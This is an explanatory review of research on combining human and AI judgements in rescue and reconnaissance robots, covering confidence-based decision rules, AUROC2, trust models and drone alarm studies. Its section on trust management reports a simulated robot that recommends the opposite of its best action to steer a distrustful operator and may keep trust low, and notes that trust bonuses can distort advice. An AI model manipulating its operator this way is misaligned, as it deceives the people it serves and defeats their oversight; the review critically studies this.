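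The rule's success depended on the quality of members' confidence ratings as well as their skill. The researchers used AUROC2 to measure how well each person's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The better member alone outperformed the rule when both members scored below 0.55, but the rule did clearly better when one scored above 0.65 and the other below 0.55.

Nguyen and colleagues report that the rule performed better for pairs in which both members scored above 0.65, with a t of 1.39 and a p below 0.0001. A t value is a difference divided by its uncertainty, and p is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. With this many pairs, a t of 1.39 corresponds to a p of about one in six, so one of the numbers must be wrong. If the t is right, the study has not shown a gain for the pairs that should have benefited most.

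The other p-values in the pairs study are also too small, because the tests treat the 3,160 pairs as independent even though each person belongs to 79 of them. The paper counts 1,932 disagreements in total, fewer than one per pair, so the accuracy of any single pair would be estimated from very little data. Bahrami's and Bang's groups had both reported the harmful effect of a skill gap years earlier, although the paper describes it as a first observation. The new finding is that the effect appears when people have to act to get their evidence.

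### The human-AI experiment

In August 2025, Nguyen and colleagues published the version of the experiment with an AI. They again recruited 100 people for 100 trials each, and again analysed 80, excluding those who were right less than 65% of the time or gave the same confidence rating in more than 95 trials. The participants drove two copies of a small wheeled robot through a doorway towards a traffic cone. Six starting positions and four doorways gave 24 layouts.

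At the end of each trial, the participant chose the robot they thought had less control delay and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The screen then showed the AI's choice and its confidence on the same scale, and the participant could keep their answer or change it. The researchers could then compare the participant's first answer, their final answer, and the answer that the maximum-confidence rule would have picked.

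The program adjusted the difficulty to each person. After two right answers in a row, it reduced the difference between the robots' delays by 20 milliseconds, and after one wrong answer it increased the difference by the same amount. The difficulty settles where the next change is equally likely to make the task harder or easier, which happens when the chance of two right answers in a row is one half. The chance of one right answer is then √0.5, or about 71%, so everybody ended up with an accuracy of around 70%, however good they were at sensing delay.

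The AI was a stand-in that did not watch the robots, and its accuracy was fixed at 70%. The researchers took its confidence ratings from 100 earlier participants who had done the task without an AI. They sorted these ratings by difficulty and by whether the person had been right. In each trial, the program drew a rating from the collection for that difficulty, so the AI's confidence was human-like by design.

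The experiment used two versions of the AI. The good AI drew its ratings from earlier participants with an AUROC2 of at least 0.65, and the poor AI from participants with an AUROC2 of at most 0.55. Of the 80 people analysed, 42 worked with the good AI and 38 with the poor one.

### Computing AUROC2

Suppose a participant is right in 70 trials out of 100 and uses the four ratings as follows.

| Confidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share of right answers at this level or above | Share of wrong answers at this level or above |
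|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 6 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 21 | 6 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 14 | 9 | 90% | 70% |
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns give the points of a curve, with the share of wrong answers on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. The curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.2, 0.4), (0.4, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) to (1, 1). AUROC2 is the area under it. The four strips between neighbouring points have areas of 0.04, 0.11, 0.24 and 0.285, which add up to 0.675. If confidence carried no information, the two shares would be equal at every point, so the curve would be a diagonal line and the area would be 0.5.

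Comparing answers directly gives the same result. If someone picks one of the 70 right answers and one of the 30 wrong ones at random, the right answer has the higher rating 56% of the time and the two ratings are equal 23% of the time. Counting each tie as half gives 56% + 11.5% = 67.5%. The procedure in the pairs study first adds 0.5 to every count so that no rating level is empty, which lowers the figure to 67%.

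AUROC2 depends only on the order of the ratings. Replacing every 4 with 40 and every 3 with 30 would not change it. It therefore measures metacognitive sensitivity, although Nguyen and colleagues call it calibration. Their experiment could not have measured calibration in the strict sense, because a 3 on a four-point scale is not a probability that can be compared with how often the participant was right. Their formal description of the rule assumes that both judges state calibrated probabilities, which the participants did not do.

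AUROC2 is still the measure that matters for this rule. When two judges disagree over a two-way choice, exactly one is right, and the rule succeeds if that judge is more confident. AUROC2 also compares confidence in a correct answer with confidence in an incorrect one, but both ratings come from the same judge. If the two judges use the confidence scale in the same way and make independent errors, and a coin toss settles ties, the rule's success rate in disagreements should be about equal to their AUROC2.

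Two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are both right in 49 trials out of 100, both wrong in 9, and disagree in 42. With an AUROC2 of 0.65, following the more confident judge gives the right answer in about 27 of the 42 disagreements, for a total of 76 right answers. With an AUROC2 of 0.5, it gives the right answer in 21, for a total of 70, the same as either judge alone.

### What happened when they disagreed

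When participants changed their answers, the changes helped more often with the good AI than with the poor one. Nguyen and colleagues report that 42.53% of changes with the good AI went from wrong to right, and 10.95% from right to wrong. With the poor AI, the figures were 28.41% and 25.58%. Both AIs were right equally often, so the difference came from their confidence. A confidence rating of 4 from the poor AI gave participants little more reason to switch than a rating of 1, but many seem to have switched anyway.

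With the good AI, the rule was right 64.28% of the time, compared with 60.24% for the operators' final answers, which they gave after seeing the same advice. The rule also beat a Thompson sampling bandit, a program that learns from past results which of two options succeeds more often while still occasionally trying the weaker one. The bandit was easy to beat because the operator and the AI were both right about 70% of the time, so it could gain very little by looking for the better judge. Still, the result shows that confidence in the individual case contains information that a judge's overall record does not.

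With the poor AI, the rule lost its advantage. Nguyen and colleagues paired the poor AI's answers with those of all participants who had faced the same delays, and the better member of each pair did slightly better than the rule. They attribute this to the poor AI often giving high confidence ratings to wrong answers, which led the rule to override operators who were right.

### Figures that don't fit together

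Every change of answer in a two-way choice is either for the better or for the worse. The researchers say they divided each kind of change by the total number of changes, so the two shares should add up to 100%. They add up to 53.48% for the good AI and 53.99% for the poor one. The two shares may have different bases. For example, changes for the better could be a share of the wrong first answers, and changes for the worse a share of the right ones. Comparing the two AIs is safer, since the researchers presumably used the same method for both. The share of changes for the better was about one and a half times as high with the good AI as with the poor one, and the share for the worse was less than half as high.

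The paper also reports two accuracies for the rule with the good AI. It gives 64.28% when comparing the rule with operators' final answers, and 74.95% when comparing the good AI with the poor AI, with which the rule reached 70.47%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that the first figure covers only disagreements, which the paper says it concentrates on, and the second covers all trials. For judges with an AUROC2 of 0.65, the calculation above predicts about 65% in disagreements and 76% overall, close to the reported figures. The 70.47% for the poor AI would then mean that the rule did hardly better than a coin toss in disagreements.

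If this reading is right, the practical gain is modest. When the operator and the AI disagreed, the operator's first answer would be right about half the time. Seeing the good AI's advice raised that to about 60%, and the rule raised it to 64%. Over all trials, including those where they agreed, the rule would beat the operator's final answer by less than 2 percentage points. Most of the benefit came from adding a second judge whose confidence was informative, and a smaller part came from taking the final choice away from the operator.

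A third problem is that the statistics reported for the poor AI are inconsistent. The paper gives a t of −1.15 and a p below 0.001 for the better member's advantage over the rule. A t of that size corresponds to a p of about 0.25, meaning chance alone would produce a difference like this in about one comparison out of four. According to the abstract, pairing people with a poor AI hurts performance, but if the t is correct, the test shows only that the rule failed to help. The pairs study gives some independent support for harm, because the rule did clearly worse there than the better member when both people had uninformative confidence.

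The large t values elsewhere in the paper also need some discounting, because the main comparison treats thousands of single trials as independent evidence when they come from 80 people, each with their own habits in using the confidence scale. The precision of the result is therefore not believable, but its direction is, since it agrees with the human pairs and with the arithmetic.

Nguyen and colleagues do not appear to have published a later version that clears up these points. Nguyen, Bhattacharyya and colleagues came to the same conclusions in an earlier workshop paper on the experiment, *Is Confidence All You Need?* (2025).

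### Equal skill and a shared scale

The experiment gave the rule nearly ideal conditions. Adjusting the difficulty kept every participant's accuracy near 70%, and the researchers set the AI's accuracy to 70% and excluded everyone below 65%. The results from human pairs suggest that the rule works best when the two judges are equally good. A current detector may be far better than its operator at finding people in clear air and far worse in thick dust. In either case, the rule would let the weaker judge decide too many disagreements.

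The AI's confidence ratings also came originally from human participants, so a 3 from the AI meant roughly the same as a 3 from a participant. Real detectors do not share this human scale. If a detector reports at least 95% for nearly every object and the operator seldom claims more than 80%, the rule amounts to always following the detector, even if the detector has an excellent AUROC2. Sensitivity is measured for each judge separately, so it does not guarantee that two judges' ratings are comparable.

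Koriat dealt with this by rescaling everyone's ratings to the same average and spread. Bang and colleagues found that rescaling helped slightly when the two people were about equally good and hurt slightly when they were not, since some people are less confident because they are worse at the task. A robot team would do better to recalibrate both judges from their records. If the operator has been right in 60% of the cases they rated 3 and the detector in 85% of those it rated "95%", the rule should compare 60 with 85. Even then there is no guarantee, because the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to calibrated judges.

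Because the scale has only four levels, two judges who used it like the participant in the table would tie in almost a quarter of their disagreements. The paper does not state how ties were settled. In their own test of raw ratings, Bang and colleagues settled ties by picking one of the two answers at random. A rescue team could do better by treating a tie as a signal to look again, since a tie gives no reason to prefer either judge's answer.

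The stand-in AI may also have made the rule look better than it is. If the program chose the AI's errors at random within each level of difficulty, as the description suggests, they were unrelated to whatever misled the participant in that trial. A detector that analyses the same jerky video as the operator would tend to fail on the same trials. There would then be fewer disagreements for the rule to resolve, and more cases in which both judges are confidently wrong and the rule doesn't apply. Nguyen and colleagues list the stand-in AI among their limitations and plan to use trained AIs.

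### How an AI's confidence changes the operator's

The rule requires the operator's confidence to be independent of the AI's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, tested whether people's confidence stays independent when they work with an AI. They gave 270 people three sets of 40 income-prediction tasks. Participants did the first set alone, the second with an AI that stated its confidence, and the third alone again. During the second set, participants' confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's, and it was still closer to the AI's in the third set.

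The researchers varied whether the AI acted as an adviser, an equal partner or a decision-maker under human supervision, and whether people learned immediately if they had been right. Immediate feedback weakened the convergence but didn't remove it. Earlier studies had found the same effect between people who work together, and Li and colleagues suggest that people may treat the computer like a colleague and imitate it without noticing.

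When an operator's confidence shifts but their skill doesn't, their calibration improves or worsens. An underconfident operator who works with a more confident AI may become better calibrated by accident. The effect on the maximum-confidence rule depends on how the ratings shift. If an operator starts to give a 3 where they would have given a 2, and a 2 where they would have given a 1, the order of their ratings and their AUROC2 stay about the same, but the rule now picks their answer in some disagreements where it used to pick the AI's. If their ratings bunch together around the AI's usual level, their sensitivity falls and there are more ties.

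Asking the operator to answer first only partly protects their confidence ratings from the AI's influence. In the Oxford experiment, participants rated their first answer before they saw the AI's rating for that trial, but by the fiftieth trial they had already seen 49 of its ratings. This influence persists after the AI is gone, so it could easily affect the operator's next first answer. A team that measured how often its operators were right at each confidence rating before they worked with the AI would need to measure it again afterwards.

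Nguyen and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this. The further the distribution of a participant's ratings was from the AI's, the less accurate the participant's final answers were. This distance accounted for about 18% of the differences in accuracy between participants. The correlation may not be causal, since a participant who presses 4 out of boredom would be both far from the AI and often wrong. But the two findings are compatible. It helps if the operator and the AI mean the same thing by a 3, but it does harm if the operator starts giving a 3 in the same cases as the AI, because then the second judgement adds nothing.

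Handing over part of the work may have a similar effect even without a confidence display. Cheatle and Banks (2026) gave people diagnostic tasks with different amounts of support for memory and judgement, and found that offloading these steps made people's confidence match their performance less closely. An operator whose software tracks which rooms the robot has searched and proposes what each shape is may therefore judge their own answers less accurately than they did in unaided training.

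### Choosing an adviser by its sensitivity

Many teams will keep the final decision with the operator, and the Oxford results mainly help them choose which AI to buy. The two AIs in the experiment were equally accurate, but one was clearly the better adviser. Li and Steyvers provide a way to calculate the benefit of having the better adviser.

In the model, the AI's confidence is transformed from the 0–1 scale to the whole number line, where it follows one bell-shaped distribution when the AI is right and another with a lower average when it is wrong. The distance between the two averages, divided by the standard deviation they share, is d. AUROC2 is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The ideal operator follows the AI when its confidence is above the switch-point, where the AI and the operator are equally likely to be right, and otherwise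 keeps their own answer.

To apply this model to the Oxford conditions, suppose the operator and the AI are each right 70% of the time and the AI has an AUROC2 of 0.65, which makes d about 0.54. Because their accuracies are equal, the switch-point is halfway between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. The AI's confidence is above that point for 61% of its right answers and 39% of its wrong ones. In 100 trials, the operator follows the AI 54 times and gets 42.5 right. In the other 46, they rely on their own judgment and get 32 right. The total is 74.5, compared with 70 for either alone.

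With an AUROC2 of 0.55, the same calculation gives 71.5. The 3-point gap between the two AIs comes entirely from how informative their confidence is. To close it, the AI with the lower AUROC2 would have to be right about 74% of the time instead of 70%. A detector with 73% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.55 would leave this operator slightly worse off than one with 70% accuracy and an AUROC2 of 0.65, despite its higher accuracy.

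These totals are for an operator who knows the switch-point and always acts on it. The Oxford participants did not come close to that with the poor AI, since they switched from right to wrong almost as often as from wrong to right. A real operator may therefore lose more from uninformative confidence than the model predicts. The calculation also uses the simplest case of the model, in which the operator has the same confidence in every trial. Li and Steyvers also work out the general case, in which the operator's confidence varies. An operator who can tell their own good answers from their bad ones could get more out of either AI.

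Li and Steyvers tested the prediction with a simpler task than driving a robot. Participants watched three-second animations of falling coloured dots and named the most frequent colour, with help from an AI whose accuracy and sensitivity differed between participants. People made better decisions with the more sensitive AIs, in some comparisons even when those AIs were less accurate. The researchers also found that sensitivity varied widely across image classifiers and language models, especially among the language models, and that accuracy was an imperfect guide to it. A buyer who knows only a detector's accuracy still needs to find out its AUROC2, preferably on footage from the kind of building where the robot will work.

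## Reconnaissance robots: how trust changes as advice proves right or wrong

An operator can learn how far to rely on a robot's advice only by seeing whether earlier advice was right. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, built a simulated mission in which people saw this within moments. A person and a robot search eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scans each building first, using a sensor for chemical and similar weapons, a camera to spot gunmen and a microphone to pick up conversation. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before going in.

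The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it is fatal, and the team then has to search the whole town again.

### When explanations helped

Wang and colleagues analysed data from 140 people, each of whom did three missions with one version of the robot. The high-ability version was always right. The low-ability version had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe but never the reverse. About one in six of its recommendations was wrong.

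Some versions gave only the verdict. Others added a confidence level, such as 78%, or described what each of the three sensors had found. The confidence level was informative because it was lower when the robot's sensors conflicted, for example when the camera showed nobody but the microphone picked up a suspicious conversation. The table gives the averages for people who worked with the low-ability robot.

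| | Confidence level | Sensor findings | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 6.15 | 6.07 | 4.31 |
| Recommendations followed | 84.6% | 81.5% | 74.2% |
| Correct decisions | 91.9% | 87.0% | 71.9% |
| Successful missions | 97.1% | 93.7% | 52.2% |

Both explanations clearly increased trust, correct decisions and mission success, but the differences in how often people followed the robot were too small to distinguish from chance.

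These averages give a rough estimate of how often people followed right and wrong recommendations. About 16.7 of every 100 recommendations were wrong. Subtracting the number of correct decisions from the number of recommendations followed gives the number of wrong recommendations followed minus the number of wrong ones rejected. For people given no explanation, this difference is 2.3, so they followed about 9.5 of the 16.7 wrong recommendations (57%) and about 78% of the right ones. People given the confidence level followed about 28% of the wrong recommendations and 96% of the right ones. The estimate is rough because people who were killed searched some buildings twice, but it suggests that the explanations worked mainly by helping people choose when to follow a recommendation.

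Always following the low-ability robot would have given about 83% correct decisions, more than people managed without an explanation. It would also have killed them each time the camera missed a gunman and they went in unprotected. Wearing the gear every time would have prevented every death but would have taken longer. A fatal entry and a wasted minute lower the percentage of correct decisions equally, so mission success is the more useful measure here.

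With the high-ability robot, neither explanation made a significant difference. People followed 93% of its recommendations without an explanation and 88% when it stated its confidence. That gap could be due to chance, but an always-correct robot that reports 78% confidence understates its accuracy, which gives people a reason to override it.

An explanation also has to help the person decide. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), describes a version that reported only the weapons sensor and the camera. (A POMDP is a mathematical model for planning when the true situation is hidden.) With the low-ability robot, people who received this explanation made the correct decision 74% of the time and succeeded in 43% of missions, no better than people with no explanation. They could learn that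 the camera was unreliable, but they could not tell from "no gunmen seen" whether it had failed in that particular building. The microphone report, which this version left out, gave separate evidence of whether gunmen were there.

Most of the averages in the two papers are identical, so they share data and the companion paper is not an independent confirmation. It also reveals two weaknesses in the main comparison. First, the study compares people recruited at different times, because the groups with no explanation and with two sensors took part in a first round, and the groups with three sensors and with confidence levels took part in a second. Second, the researchers excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. If those who gave up were doing badly, excluding them made the explanations look better than they were. The gap in mission success is so large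 that these problems probably don't account for all of it.

### Trust after a mistake

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, looked at what 105 people working with the faulty robot did just before and after it made a mistake. Trust was highest among those who rejected the wrong recommendation and then followed the next, correct one. It was lower among those who followed the wrong recommendation, whatever they did next, and among those who rejected both.

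In the third mission, trust was also more closely correlated with making correct decisions (0.54, where 1 is a perfect correlation) than with following the robot (0.28). Wang and colleagues suggest that trust may depend on understanding when the robot is right or wrong. The type of explanation could account for part of this link, because people who received a useful one both made better decisions and trusted the robot more. Either way, an operator who overrides the robot does not necessarily distrust it, and a program that treats every override as a sign of distrust would misjudge the best operators.

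### A model of trust over time

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two running totals. The first, α, counts good experiences with the robot, and the second, β, counts bad ones. Their starting values represent the attitude a person brings to the mission. The model treats the trust a person reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a draw from a Beta distribution, a curve over that range whose average is

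trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, wˢ, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, wᶠ, to β. These amounts differ from person to person, and the program estimates them from each person's earlier trust reports.

Suppose a person starts with α = 6 and β = 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. The robot then gives five recommendations, and only the third is wrong.

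| Recommendation | Outcome | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | Right | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| 2 | Right | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 3 | Wrong | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | Right | 9 | 4 | 69% |
| 5 | Right | 10 | 4 | 71% |

The robot has been right four times out of five, but trust is lower than at the start. After the failure, the robot needs eight successes in a row to bring trust back to 80%.

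A failure usually changes trust more than a success does, for two reasons. First, when trust is already high, it has more room to fall than to rise. If t is current trust and D is α + β, a success raises trust by wˢ(1 − t)/(D + wˢ) and a failure lowers it by wᶠt/(D + wᶠ). At 80% trust and D = 10, a success with wˢ = 1 raises trust by 1.8 percentage points, while a failure with wᶠ = 1 lowers it by 7.3. Second, wᶠ is larger than wˢ for most people, as Guo and Yang found when they fitted the model to data. With wᶠ = 2, the same failure lowers trust by 13.3 points.

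Because D grows with every recommendation, each new outcome matters less than the one before. A person with ten times as much experience, α = 80 and β = 20, would drop only from 80% to 78% after the same failure. For a robot that is right with probability r, trust eventually settles at

r wˢ / (r wˢ + (1 − r) wᶠ)

With the values in the example, trust in a robot that is right 80% of the time settles at 67%. It settles at 80% only if successes and failures have equal weight. If a trust of 67% means the person expects the robot to be right 67% of the time, the person will under-trust it however long they work together. But people may report lower trust because they care more about the robot's failures than its successes, which would be reasonable when a failure can kill them.

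In the model, the order of successes and failures does not affect the final level of trust. If the wrong recommendation had come first, trust would have dropped to 60% and then climbed to the same 71%. Order may matter for real people, however. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which early drops in a robot's reliability lowered trust much more than later ones.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from an experiment on drone alarms, who had reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model used each person's first ten reports and then every tenth one to predict the rest. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models, though Guo and Yang let the older models use only the drones' performance history. The model assumes that the robot's reliability stays constant and that the person learns immediately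 whether the robot succeeded. If an operator never finds out whether a distant shape was a survivor, the model has no success or failure to add to its totals.

### People who respond differently

The model doesn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into three groups. Reported trust changed roughly as the model predicts in "Bayesian decision makers", swung up and down in "oscillators", and stayed low in "disbelievers". *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found the same groups among 130 people, with 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. All three groups appeared whether the automation was more or less reliable. Some operators therefore report low trust even in automation with a good record.

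*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) looked for traits that go with these patterns. Its 45 participants searched 100 houses with advice from a drone. Before the experiment, disbelievers expected less of automation than the other two groups did. They were also less extroverted than oscillators. The personality result needs confirmation because the sample was small, but a short questionnaire about expectations before a mission might identify people who are likely to dismiss good advice.

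*Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 51 people who supervised a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely the robots spread out. A wider formation searched faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Participants reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The researchers compared the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with their long-term rate to tell whether they were doing better or worse than usual, and fitted a separate equation for trust in each case.

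They called 59.2% of people "ambivalent", 32.6% "pessimistic" (trust falls quickly and rises slowly) and 8.2% "optimistic" (the reverse). These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49, and the paper doesn't account for the other two. Even in the ambivalent group, trust responded nearly three times as strongly to worse performance as to better, which fits Guo and Yang's finding that failures affect trust more than successes do.

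There is reason to be cautious about these labels. In the fitted equations for the pessimistic group, better recent performance slightly lowers trust, and it is hard to believe that a third of all supervisors respond this way. The optimistic group contains only four people. The supervisor's choice of formation also affected how many survivors the robots found, so a careful supervisor might blame a slow period on that choice and leave their trust unchanged.

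### Doubting the facts or weighing the costs differently

Advice about protective gear depends on how likely a threat is and how bad an injury would be compared with a delay. An operator can reject the advice because they disagree about either one.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) separates the two in a simulated reconnaissance mission. The robot recommends whether to send in an armoured robot for protection before a soldier enters a building. The soldier and the robot each give health a weight w between 0 and 1 and time a weight 1 − w. In the simulation, an injury and the time taken to deploy the armoured robot each count as a loss of 10 units before weighting. If p is the probability of a threat, the expected loss is 10wp without protection and 10(1 − w) with it. Protection is therefore better when p is above (1 − w)/w.

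Suppose the soldier gives health a weight of 0.8 and the robot gives it 0.5. The soldier should want protection whenever the probability of a threat is above 25%, but the robot's threshold is 100%, so it recommends protection only when it is certain. If the robot estimates a 60% probability, the soldier can accept that estimate and still be right, by their own values, to override its advice. The robot's excellent record at detecting gunmen is no reason to defer here, and the maximum-confidence rule doesn't help, because the two agree on the probability. If the soldier instead thinks the probability is 10%, they disagree about the evidence, and each side's record and sensors matter.

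A robot may recommend going in without protection because it estimates a high probability that the building is empty, or because it gives more weight to time. The operator can tell which only if the robot reports that probability separately from its recommendation.

In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, trust fell when the robot's weights differed from the person's and threats were common, but the mismatch did little harm when threats were rare. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments on this question with students, 30 in one and 24 in the other. Each participant did three missions of 40 buildings with three versions of the robot. Two versions kept fixed weights, and the third inferred the participant's weights from their choices and adopted them.

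In the experiment with 30 people, the program started with a good estimate of how participants value health and time, based on data from earlier participants. Adapting to each individual had no significant effect on trust, and participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on one of the fixed versions. In the experiment with 24 people, the program had no such estimate. Average trust was 65% with the adaptive robot and 42% and 45% with the other two. Participants also agreed with the adaptive robot's advice at about 36 of the 40 buildings, compared with 28 or 29 for the others.

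Despite the higher trust and agreement, the team's performance did not differ significantly between the versions. Participants saw the drone's threat estimate at each building, and the researchers' later chapter suggests that this was usually enough for them to decide without the robot. The adaptive robot had learned to recommend what they would have chosen anyway. This made the work feel easier, but the rate of agreement with such a robot is a poor measure of how much its advice contributes.

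A program that learns a soldier's values from their choices can also confuse the two grounds for override. Suppose a soldier insists on protection because they saw a figure at a window and the drone missed it. The program will infer that the soldier is unusually cautious and will recommend protection at later buildings where the soldier has no doubts about the estimate. Asking the soldier "Is the estimate wrong, or do you want more protection at this level of risk?" would avoid the mistake.

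Trust can be low even when the robot and the soldier have identical values. These studies count a recommendation as a success if it turned out better for the person than the alternative. Suppose the robot and the soldier both give health a weight of 0.8 and know only that 30% of buildings contain a threat. The robot should always recommend protection, because 30% is above the 25% threshold, but the protection proves unnecessary in 70% of buildings. If each of these counts as a failure, trust settles at about 18% with the weights from the earlier example. Bhat and colleagues found a similar fall in trust when a very cautious simulated person worked with an equally cautious robot. Operators need to know beforehand that this kind of advice will usually look wrong afterwards, even when it is good.

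Bhat and colleagues also point out that one person's values may not be the best ones for the team. A soldier may rightly care most about avoiding injury, while a commander has to consider how a delay would harm people elsewhere. Webb and Hunt include commanders and political decision-makers among the people whose values should guide the robot. Those people should therefore decide before the mission whether an operator may override a recommendation because of the injury or delay it could cause.

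### Should a robot manage the operator's trust?

A robot that can predict trust can also plan to change it. Williams and colleagues intend to develop a system to guide the supervisor's trust towards an appropriate level. In the table-clearing task of *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the robot could build trust by starting with easy objects, then move fragile ones later, when people were less likely to stop it. This changes the order of the work without misleading anyone about the facts.

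Managing trust through the advice itself is more troubling. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that assumes a distrustful person will do the opposite of what it recommends. If the robot plans only for the success of the mission, it may recommend the opposite of the action it rates best, and may even keep trust low so that the trick keeps working. An operator who hears "no gear needed" can then no longer infer that the robot has assessed the building as safe, so none of the methods for combining two judgements will work with its advice.

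Guo and colleagues call this behaviour manipulative and warn that it could eventually lead people to stop using the robot. To prevent it, they give the robot a bonus in its planning whenever its advice raises trust, with the largest bonuses early in the mission. They report that this builds trust without much loss in performance. Bhat and colleagues gave a similar bonus to the drone that advised their 45 participants.

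The trust bonus can also distort the robot's advice. For example, the soldier who gives health a weight of 0.8 might reach a building with a 30% chance of a threat. Going in unprotected has an expected loss of 2.4 units and using protection has a loss of 2, so a robot with the same weights and no trust bonus would recommend protection. But "go in unprotected" will look right 70% of the time, and "use protection" only 30%. If the soldier follows the advice, any trust bonus above 1 unit will make the robot favor the riskier recommendation. Since the bonus is largest at the start, the advice may be most distorted while the operator is forming an opinion of the robot.

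Webb and Hunt defend active trust management as a way to keep trust good enough for the task. Operators who distrust a capable robot may ignore a warning that would have saved them, and going by the Beta model, experience alone may not correct their distrust. For Webb and Hunt, trust management also includes lowering trust when the robot is badly suited to a task, or giving the human more control so that less trust is needed. They would train people before a mission in how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail.

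This is a good defence of training, honest explanations and changes in who has control, all of which leave the robot's judgement intact. It does not justify changing a recommendation or a stated probability to make the operator trust the robot more or less. Higher trust is also a poor goal in itself. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) found the highest trust, 73 on a scale of 100, in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only a third of tasks succeeded. A designer who wants the robot to adapt to its operator would do better to reward it for the operator's correct decisions, and to prevent any reward for trust from influencing its probability estimates.

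## Drone threat alarms: false alarms, misses and what the operator is shown

The reconnaissance robot assessed every building, but a drone's alarm sounds only when its detector finds something, so the operator also has to decide how to interpret silence. In the usual experiment, an operator flies or monitors one or more simulated drones while an imperfect detector checks the camera images for threats or the gauges for faults. The operator can inspect the images or gauges directly, but only by neglecting other work.

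In 2001, Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means continuing other work while it is quiet. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, because "reliance" can also mean following advice in general.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because an operator who has interrupted other work several times for no reason has a reason to respond more slowly to the next alarm. They give the operator no reason to doubt that all is well when the alarm is silent. Misses should mainly reduce reliance on that silence. An operator who knows that the alarm misses faults has to keep checking the gauges, but can still respond at once when it sounds.

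### Student pilots with a faulty alarm

Dixon and Wickens tested this prediction in two drone simulations published in 2006. They varied how reliable the alarm was and whether it tended to produce misses or false alarms. More misses made pilots worse at their other monitoring work, and more false alarms made them worse at responding to system failures.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) also recorded where pilots looked. Their 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and reported what they saw there. On the way, they searched for small camouflaged objects and watched the gauges for ten system failures, each lasting 30 seconds.

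One group of pilots had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm missed one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms. The fourth group's alarm missed three failures and gave one false alarm. Pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which error it tended to make.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
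| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Camouflaged objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges as quickly after an alarm as pilots with a perfect alarm. But between alarms they spent more than three times as much of their looking time on the gauges, and found fewer camouflaged objects. Pilots whose alarm gave more false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alarm. Wickens and colleagues infer that these pilots then spent about seven more seconds checking the gauges before responding.

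The two effects were not fully separate. Although its alarm caught nearly every failure, the false-alarm group looked at the gauges about as much as pilots with no alarm. The false alarms had apparently also made them less sure that a silent alarm meant nothing had failed.

The contrast between 4 seconds and 16 is the most convincing result. Each group had only about ten pilots, and the drop in camouflaged objects found could be due to chance. Pilots without an alarm can't have responded after an average of 11.5 seconds if they first looked after 19, so those two figures probably cover different sets of failures.

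False alarms are usually more noticeable than misses, which might by itself explain why people react to them differently. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both errors equally noticeable in a drone collision-avoidance task with 68 participants. False alarms still lowered compliance with alarms more than misses did, and misses still lowered reliance on silence more. Both lowered trust by similar amounts, so a designer could not use a trust questionnaire to tell which kind of error was causing the problem. Yamani (2025) reports in slides on the same experiment, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, that trust accounted for some of the errors' effect on compliance but not for their effect on reliance on silence.

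### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

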